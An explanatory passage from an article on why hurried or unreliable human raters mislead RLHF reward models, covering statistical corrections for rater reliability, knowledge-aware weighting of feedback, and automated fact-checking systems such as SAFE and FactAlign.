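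On FACTS, the set of fact-checking questions in that study, accuracy was 26.3 points lower for groups who saw the candidates. The assistant couldn't search the web for these questions, so raters may have trusted an AI that hadn't looked anything up. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, and other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. They also chose tasks that AI models often get wrong, which makes misleading advice more common than it would be in ordinary work.

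### Correcting choices after the fact

A developer that can't afford more checks could try to allow for their absence when training the reward model. Many proposals do this by giving each rater a reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a version in which a number β measures how closely a rater's choices follow the scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta(s_A - s_B))$$

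A rater with a β near zero chooses almost at random, so her choices have little effect on the scores. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability from conflicting judgements of the same comparison and weights each comparison accordingly. Without known answers, such estimates can favor skimmers, as agreement scores do.

Even a perfect estimate of reliability can make matters worse if the developer has the wrong idea of what unreliable raters do. In one of Liu and colleagues' models, a rater judges properly with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. If an answer wins a share *p* of the votes, the share it would win among proper judgements is

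$$p^* = \frac{p - (1-\theta)/2}{\theta}$$

Suppose the confident wrong answer wins 63% of the time, as it did earlier when raters checked one comparison in ten and otherwise picked it 70% of the time. If the developer assumes that half the choices were proper judgements and the rest were random, the formula estimates that the wrong answer won 76% of the proper judgements, which increases its lead. If the developer correctly assumes that only one choice in ten was a proper judgement, the estimate is 180%. That is impossible, so the developer should realise that the other choices weren't random.

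The developer can fix this by replacing the one-half in the formula with the surface preference *a*, here 70%. The corrected share is then

$$p^* = \frac{0.63 - 0.9 \times 0.7}{0.1} = 0$$

This is right, because every check in that example found the truth. But the developer needs a very accurate estimate of *a*. If it uses 67% instead of 70%, the formula wrongly gives 27%. When raters check half their comparisons, the same error in *a* gives only 3%. The correction is therefore most reliable when raters check often, which is when it is needed least. A firm could estimate both numbers from plausible gold questions and records of which pages raters opened.

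*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, presented at a workshop at the 2024 ICML machine learning conference, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model to account for what a rater is likely to know, and so for how well her choice probably reflects what she values. Suppose a rater knows capital cities but not the history of telegraph cables. The developer can give more weight to her choices about capitals, where she prefers correct answers, and hope that the reward model learns to prefer correct answers on other subjects too. In a test with raters who were likely to be unreliable, this method gave factuality more weight than existing methods.

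The method doesn't require raters to do anything differently, so it is cheap. However, it can't give the reward model the date when the first cable carried a message, and it depends on guessing correctly what each rater knows. Discarding doubtful labels may not help either. In the 2020 summary project, OpenAI found that dropping raters with low agreement didn't improve the reward model, and that low-confidence labels were still worth keeping.

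### Handing the question to software

When software checks math answers against known solutions and code against tests, neither a rater's haste nor an answer's confident tone affects the score. But someone has to supply the solutions and tests, and Wen and colleagues' experiment showed that the tests have to be thorough.

Developers can now leave short factual questions to software almost as easily. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of the short questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, while a majority vote of paid participants was right on 81.7%. On FACTS Search, the AI scored 86.7% and the majority vote 69.4%. A developer that sends questions like these to ordinary raters may be paying for less accurate judgements. On one of the deception sets, though, people did about as well as the AI (83.3% to 81.7%).

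Longer answers require software that can find its own evidence. SAFE, a system that Wei and colleagues described in 2024, splits an answer into individual facts and searches the web for each. *FactAlign* (2024) adapted it to measure the accuracy of models trained to be more factual, replacing Google Search with Wikipedia partly to save money. The adapted version's count of supported facts had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's. The correlation was 0.82 for unsupported facts, which matter more for catching errors. These figures measure agreement between two programs, and both could make the same mistakes.

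A program limited to Wikipedia could probably settle the date of the first telegraph cable. It would do poorly on yesterday's news or a figure in a private report, and it might stop at the first page that seems to confirm a claim, as a hurried rater does. People are still needed when sources conflict, when nobody has written tests for a piece of code, or when the question is whether advice suits the person who asked. They also have to prepare the material that automatic checkers learn from. Trained raters wrote example fact-checks for Jain and colleagues' AI, and three others judged each sentence used to test it.

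If software handles the easy claims, raters are left with the slow ones. Jain and colleagues' participants judged 25.2 sentences an hour when they worked through the whole set, but only 14.2 when the researchers gave them just the sentences on which the AI was less certain, although some of that time went on reading the AI's output. A firm that kept its old target of 25 an hour would allow 2.4 minutes for sentences that take more than four on average.
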